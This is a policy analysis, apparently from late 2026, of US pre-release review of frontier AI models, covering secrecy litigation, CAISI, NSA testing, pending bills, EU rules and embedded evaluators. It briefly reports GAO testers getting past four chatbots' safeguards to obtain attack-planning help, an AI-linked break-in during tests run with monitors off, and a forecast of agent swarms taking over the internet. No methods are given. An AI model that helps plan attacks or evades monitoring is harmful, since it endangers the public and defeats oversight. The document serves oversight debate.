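An agency can publish part of a sensitive test, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did in November 2026. Its investigators had got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained usable help with planning attacks from each in less than 12 hours of testing. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO released these findings but withheld the prompts and methods, and did not link its detailed findings to particular products. The companies could then respond in public. For instance, GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had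 run too few trials to compare the four products.

### Attempts to see the framework

On 3 August, a White House official told reporters that officials did not have to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. Four days later, Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details were still confidential. On 10 September, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished. The White House argued that parts of the evaluation needed to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a good reason to keep a benchmark secret, but a weaker reason to keep the rules of procedure secret.

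Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that on 7 August the nonprofit sent requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control office. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September, before any of the four had produced a document.

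The group asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of participants, and the process and criteria for granting access to models. It said it did not want the classified benchmark or thresholds. It argued that the information it requested would go out of date within weeks, as each new model passed through a review the public could not see. It also pointed out that OpenAI and outside investigators had published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after it happened. Companies and evaluators trying to prevent another such incident could not find out whether the government tested for it.

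Some of the support came from business. Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, backed the group's motion as head of Legion LegalTech, which had sued over the suspension of Fable 5. Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, backed it as a partner in a firm that founds and invests in AI companies. A state senator and the editor of Tech Policy Press also filed declarations (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

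In September the two sides reached an agreement, and the group narrowed its request in a joint report to the court on the 15th. It now asked for the framework, the terms companies receive for joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the documents naming trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. On 2 November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had withheld key documents despite the agreement.

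The White House withheld every record it found. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the letter and its attached list by the small news site Bot Mutiny, counts 30 records totaling 60 pages.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileges for internal advice |
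| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileges for internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The list shows that the framework is only seven pages long, so it may leave many procedural questions to the officials who run each review. The 28 messages name partners cleared for early access to "a covered model", which is the strongest public sign so far that officials have treated at least one model as covered. But the earliest message, sent the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, predates the framework by more than a month, so officials may have used the term loosely.

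ONCD also explained that the partners came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that companies proposed customers and officials then approved them. Secrecy protects developers here, since such a list would be valuable to a rival.

The national security exemption may be hard to defend for the framework itself. The exemption covers only properly classified information, and the White House official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or may have classified only some passages. ONCD maintained that it could not release any part of the seven pages, which is hard to believe if they include a deadline or an appeals procedure. The only record ONCD offered on legal authority is a draft written nine days before Trump signed the order.

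No court is known to have ruled on these claims by early December. Congress may get the framework sooner. Democrats won both chambers in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The chairs can issue subpoenas from January. The exemptions in the records law do not apply to Congress, although the White House could claim executive privilege.

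### CAISI's leadership, budget and reporting line

The administration hired a CAISI director in April and fired him within days, as Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in as acting director. CAISI has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, with no known public explanation, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

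CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Anthropic took in that much roughly every 80 minutes in the third quarter. CAISI borrows experts from other agencies, so its budget understates what the government can bring to a test, but CAISI still has to prepare the tests and deal with at least five developers.

CAISI got its new name, which includes the words "Super Intelligence", soon after Trump adopted that as the government's term for AI on 29 September. A change in who directs its staff would matter more for its independence. Two former officials told Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not identify. The former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, knew of the arrangement from conversations that were still going on, so it may have changed since. The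 White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think a connection to the president's staff would give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. That argument has some force because CAISI depends on persuasion, and a developer is more likely to delay a launch if the White House supports the testers' advice.

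CAISI was never fully independent, because it belongs to a department run by a member of the president's cabinet. That cabinet member suspended Fable 5 even though, according to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly of the model's safeguards. The testers might have made that view heard before the suspension if they had direct access to the White House, but they might also have hesitated to express it if they worked for the officials who wanted the restriction.

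An informal arrangement makes this danger harder to assess because there may be no written record of who can instruct the testers. If CAISI published its reports, outsiders could at least compare them with UK AISI's or a developer's own results. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but a change would be difficult to notice without the reports.

### The Super Intelligence Force

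On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Stan pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that the Force has no legal authority.

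Most of what is known about the Super Intelligence Force's duties comes from press reports of its charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the White House had not released detailed information. The Force is supposed to coordinate policy across agencies and report to Trump within 120 days, around February 2027. The report should cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force is also reportedly meant to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

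The Force held its first meeting in the last week of October. Its tasks include considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December it met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

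None of these sources describes the Force as testing models or approving releases, but its recommendations could still influence reviews. Companies have some reason to be cautious about what they tell the Force, including about weaknesses in their models, because of who its members are. Ferguson is investigating several of these companies at the FTC, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's department is fighting Anthropic in court.

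Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Michael treat model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's role partly addresses this concern, because his agency is responsible for consumer protection. But the group of officials has no legal powers and could disappear with the next change of policy. Representative Lori Trahan criticised it for lacking a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

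### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director helps set the standard for covered models and then decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The objection slightly overstates the NSA's control, because the Treasury and CISA help design the benchmark.

A poor rule for scoring cheating could let a dangerous model through. If the threshold were too low, developers would have to decide whether to offer harmless models for review. The NSA might be slow to raise a low threshold, because it would see more models early and some would be useful for its own espionage.

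Leaving both tasks with one agency has advantages. The people who know most about foreign hacking are well placed to write the tests and interpret the results, and fewer people need access to an unreleased model. An outside check would have to preserve most of that secrecy.

The Federation therefore proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities, companies and other organisations run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. Twelve federal agencies sponsor 42 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The Federation's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them from depending on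 AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before agencies use them.

These centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. They rely on their sponsoring agencies, and the Federation sees an advantage in their existing relationships with the agencies that write the benchmark. They could probably catch a flawed test or a scoring error, but would be less likely to resist political pressure. A body that answers to Congress would be better placed to resist it. Hickok complained that the order gives GAO no role and does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

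Capacity could also be a problem. The Carnegie Mellon institute runs the centre behind VINCE, which Katie Moussouris considered underfunded.

The Federation admits that its plan would take extra time and money but gives no estimate of the delay. The delay would depend largely on what the assessors check. If they examine the benchmark whenever officials revise it, no individual launch has to wait. If they test each model at the same time as the NSA, the delay is small unless the two disagree.

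The slower version has the assessors finish before the NSA starts. If they need ten days and the government's review then takes the full 30, a developer that starts this process on the first day of its own 21 days of tests would launch 19 days late instead of nine. The extra ten days are about a fifth of the typical seven-week lead. FedRAMP is a discouraging precedent, because its approvals have often taken many months. Checking the benchmark separately from any launch would bring much of the benefit with far less delay, but it would not reveal mistakes in how the NSA applies the benchmark to a particular model.

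### What a weak reviewer costs developers

If companies take part in reviews, too few staff can create a queue, even though a developer might expect to benefit from a small, distracted reviewer. Suppose six models arrive, one every 15 days, and each review takes 30 days. Two teams could start every review immediately, but with only one team the second model waits 15 days and the sixth waits 75, which is longer than the typical lead at the top of Epoch AI's index.

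Few developers would wait that long for a voluntary review. The others would launch without one, or officials would cut the tests short. Either way, a serious flaw would be more likely to be found after launch.

In the earlier cost example, each day of delay cost Anthropic 18.4 million dollars in missed revenue. A one-day launch delay caused by a lack of staff at CAISI could therefore cost the developer more than CAISI's annual budget. This may help explain why OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies can also lend resources, as Anthropic promised to do after the Fable suspension, but then the testers depend on the companies they test.

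Unpredictable reviews also make it hard for companies to plan. Each new director can change which tests matter, and engineers then have to explain their safeguards to new people. In the Fable case, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. Published deadlines and a way to appeal would let a company plan its launch and challenge a mistake without revealing anything about the tests.

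Companies that were not at the August briefing do not know what officials expect of them, and they cannot tell whether a competitor has early access to a model they cannot yet use. An independent programmer who maintains widely used software has no visible way to apply for early access.

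## Mandatory review and continuous access as alternatives

Unlike the White House's framework, a law from Congress would be public. It could specify for every developer when a review starts, how long it lasts and what happens at the end. A House bill of November 2026 would do this by making the review compulsory. The European Union (EU) relies mainly on reports from developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies while models are in development, which would leave less testing for the weeks before a launch.

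### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Gottheimer had welcomed the June executive order but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth", in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). Under his bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. MeriTalk describes how a review would work:

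1. Before releasing a covered model, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned launch.
2. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
3. The government may extend the review by another 30 days.
4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it launches the model.
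5. If the government does not finish the review in time, the developer may launch anyway.

The bill is broader than the executive order because it covers weapons as well as hacking and requires a new review when a developer substantially modifies a model. Repeat reviews would keep evaluations from going out of date, but the burden on developers depends on which changes count as substantial. A developer that made such a change every 60 days would have a version under review half the time, or all the time if the government always used the extension.

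The effect on a launch also depends on whether trusted partners can use the model during the review. In the earlier example, a developer had 21 days of its own tests left and then planned to give partners access for 14 days before launch. Suppose the review starts on the first day. If partners have to wait for it to end, a 30-day review delays the launch by nine days and a 60-day review by 39. If partners can have the model as soon as the developer finishes its own tests, a 30-day review causes no delay and a 60-day review causes a delay of 25 days.

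The 60-day limit applies only to the review. If the NSA recommends a better filter on day 60 and the developer needs 15 days to build and test it, the launch moves to day 75, well beyond the seven weeks that a typical lead lasts.

A stricter U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with an Energy Department evaluation programme. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A new model brought in $18.4 million a day in the earlier cost example, so the minimum fine alone would not deter a large developer.

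### If the government misses the deadline

The right to launch after a missed deadline protects a developer from a review that never ends. In the earlier example of an understaffed agency, it would have helped the sixth company, which had to wait 75 days for its review to begin. The rule also gives the government a reason to hire enough testers, because the government loses its power to hold back a model if it misses the deadline.

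But the safeguard would be weakest when several powerful models arrived at once. An overworked NSA might let one through unexamined, extend every review, or issue broad recommendations on the last day to avoid losing control. A developer could also exploit the rule by handing over incomplete information and waiting for the review period to run out. To prevent this, the period should start only when the NSA has everything it needs to begin.

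US merger law deals with a similar problem. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may go ahead. If the agencies ask for more information (a "second request"), the companies normally have to wait until 30 days after they supply it, so answering slowly delays the merger. A fixed 30-day extension, as in Gottheimer's bill, makes a launch easier to plan but gives a developer less reason to answer quickly.

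The two systems differ more in what happens after an unfavourable review. To block a merger, the agencies generally have to persuade a judge. The NSA's recommendations would usually hold up a launch without a court order, so a developer that disagreed would have to contest them while its model lost value. Under either system, a company gets limited protection if the reviewers miss their deadline. The agencies can still challenge a merger after the waiting period, and the Commerce Department might still use export controls against a model. Merging companies also often sign timing agreements promising to wait longer than the law requires, and developers might agree to similar requests from the NSA.

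A serious objection to mandatory review is that it would give legal force to tests that cannot yet show whether a model is safe. METR's differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result can depend on the scoring. However, the NSA would not need a perfect measure of overall safety to recommend that a developer fix a specific flaw, such as the one CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. The objection is stronger against an open-ended recommendation to make a model "safer", so developers would need a quick way to appeal.

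Gottheimer also argues that private testers could not replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk. The point about clearances is hard to dispute, but the NSA would also need many more testers if every leading model required a review.

### Other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, contains no waiting period before a model's release. It would apply to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Trahan's office explains in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that these developers would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when they deploy it.

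The definition of deployment in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) matters for staged releases. The bill exempts access that a developer gives outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Government testers would fit this exemption, but a bank that uses the model to repair its own software might not. If it didn't, the developer would have to publish its report before giving the bank access, long before the public launch.

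Companies with more than 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion dollars in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which could see their unredacted records at any time. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies meet both thresholds. If the verification organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than 1 billion dollars in damage, in a single incident.

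The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic had no such procedure available when Lutnick suspended Fable 5 without giving a reason.

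The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this might not have stopped Lutnick's letter, because officials could still use export controls by giving another reason, such as foreign espionage.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with models already in use. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would give them 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

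The bill would have little effect before a launch. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. If officials applied this revenue test to each model separately, a new model would have no revenue from the previous year and would be exempt when the least was known about it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

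A third bill would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would authorise 20 million dollars a year, twice CAISI's current budget. Obernolte, its sponsor, called that insufficient and proposed 100 million, but withdrew the amendment so that members could settle the figure later. More money could shorten queues for testing, but it will not add testers beyond any cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee would also have to decide whether to keep such a cap.

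### Prospects after the November elections

Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill less than eight weeks before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, when bills that have not become law lapse and must be reintroduced. It went to the Energy and Commerce and the Intelligence committees. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues reported. Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that deals with the NSA, so he may have more influence over a new version in January.

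The Kill Switch bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before January, when he joins his party's House leadership. Obernolte also hoped an AI bill from the summer would pass before the new Congress met, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The original bill would stop states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers, but her version would let them keep stricter laws. She also wants developers to disclose when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and to have this work audited. These requirements would give outsiders information about how developers use AI internally, which a review tied to launches can miss.

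No floor vote on any of these bills is known as of early December. Some Republicans support stricter rules. Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026). But Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they usually need to end debate in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, therefore describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

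### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause widespread harm. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model long before its launch.

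The developer must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. It must protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. Developers that follow it send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the European market. They also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

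Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model through a programming interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue would be about 2 billion dollars, more than the estimated 1.23 billion dollar cost of a 30-day delay. The actual maximum would be lower because the law uses the previous year's turnover and the company is growing fast.

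The Commission can evaluate a model when documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. These powers do not include a waiting period in which to test every model before launch. A developer that has met its duties can otherwise launch on the day it submits its report.

This saves time, but the Commission first sees the tests the developer chose to run. For GPT-6 Astra, an honest report based only on OpenAI's tests could have reassured a regulator who would have worried after seeing UK AISI's results.

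A report on launch day can arrive too late to prevent harm, though the early notification partly addresses this by letting the Commission ask questions while the developer is still training the model. Companies also have a stronger reason to report accurately when the regulator can later inspect the model and fine them. The approach works best for risks that officials can reduce after launch, and worst for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

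### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that all leading companies have embedded evaluators. He wanted them to have "ongoing, employee-like access", according to an Associated Press summary in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Anthropic planned to give them desks, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same.

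The value of these promises depends on details such as who chooses the evaluators, which models they can see and whether they can publish without permission. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had already shown what deeper access can achieve, but it lasted only six days and came after the harm. Evaluators who already had access might have recognised the earlier warnings in May and June.

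Continuous access could also make the final review much shorter. Suppose a full evaluation takes 30 days. Evaluators who have followed a model through training can prepare their tests, study its safeguards and look for problems in early versions. They might then need only seven days to repeat the most important tests on the final version, which would fit easily into a developer's last three weeks of work. The developer could also fix a flaw found during training without postponing an announced launch date.

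The evaluators would still need some power to act on what they found. OpenAI's staff saw warnings before the break-in and let the tests continue. An outside evaluator with access but no right to alert senior managers, regulators or the public might not have prevented the break-in either.

A common worry is that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff and rely on its goodwill for access will become reluctant to criticise it. The opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* in the Washington Examiner points out that the best independent groups already depend on whatever access they can negotiate. It favours licensed verification organisations, like those in the proposed FRONTIER Act. A law could guarantee their access, and the bill would require them to disclose their funding and show their independence from the AI industry. Officials could revoke a verifier's licence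 if the models it had checked proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

However, requiring a licence does not create the expertise needed to evaluate models. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that an earlier draft of the bill required evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. According to the Washington Examiner article, however, guaranteed work would attract the money and people to develop them. That is plausible but will take time. Companies could start giving evaluators access now, while Congress waits for better methods before making launches depend on the evaluators' findings.

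### The White House accord

Outside auditors are also part of the voluntary accord that Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It cannot be enforced in court. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

An auditor of this kind mainly checks whether a company follows its own procedures. Such checks could still be useful. Even without measuring how well any model could hack, an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI had left its reasoning monitors off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

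The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the one for minimum standards on internal controls, so the first auditors may start work before there is a common standard to check companies against. The accord also does not require a company to postpone a launch if an auditor finds a problem.

### Slowing the pace of development

Amodei's essay also argued for slower AI development across the industry. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make models reliably act as people intend. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. This is one company head's forecast, but the July break-in had made a smaller version of such an attack easier to imagine.

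Unlike a 30-day review, a slowdown of a year or more would also affect training and internal use. Anthropic could introduce embedded evaluators on its own, but Amodei said slowing the whole industry would require companies to coordinate with each other and with governments around the world, including authoritarian ones.

Any participant in a slowdown could gain by continuing in secret. Embedded evaluators could help by checking whether each company kept to the agreed pace, but they would have to be present in every country that mattered. Antitrust law could be another obstacle in the United States, because it limits agreements between competitors to hold back products. A pace set by law would avoid much of that problem. A slowdown might also benefit companies that already lead the market by making it harder for newcomers to catch up, so officials would need to examine whose models the limits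 affected.

### How the approaches compare

The table compares the current American framework with Gottheimer's bill, the EU's rules and the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.

| | Voluntary window | Mandatory review | Reporting duty | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before launch | Up to 30 days, less any overlap with the developer's tests | Up to 60 days, less any overlap, plus time for required repairs | Usually none | Little, if evaluators already know the model |
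| Predictability | Low, because the threshold and procedure are secret | Better, because the review has a deadline | High, because the main thresholds and duties are public | Depends on the agreement |
| Internal use | Not required | Little, because the review is tied to release | Partial | Good, if evaluators can see internal models |
| Protection of secrets | The government gets the model, and the developer has few enforceable rights | The government gets the model and information about its training | Officials mostly receive documents | The model stays inside, but evaluators see a great deal |
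| If a developer refuses | No direct penalty, but a risk of informal pressure | It may not launch | Fines or removal from the EU market | Damage to its reputation, unless a law requires access |

The main weakness of the voluntary window is that a developer can refuse when it has most to hide. Its defenders can reply that officials can change a voluntary framework faster than Congress can change a law. They can also point out that the leading American companies have cooperated so far, but the companies did so under informal pressure, so their record is weak evidence of how a voluntary system would work without that pressure.

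Combining the two approaches could reduce both the delay and the risk of refusal. Congress could require a government review but shorten it for developers whose models independent evaluators had followed from the start. If the evaluators' evidence reduced the NSA's work from 30 days to 10, the review would fit within the 21 days of final tests in the earlier example. The NSA would still need to check the final model, and the evaluators would need a legal right to share their findings even if the developer objected.
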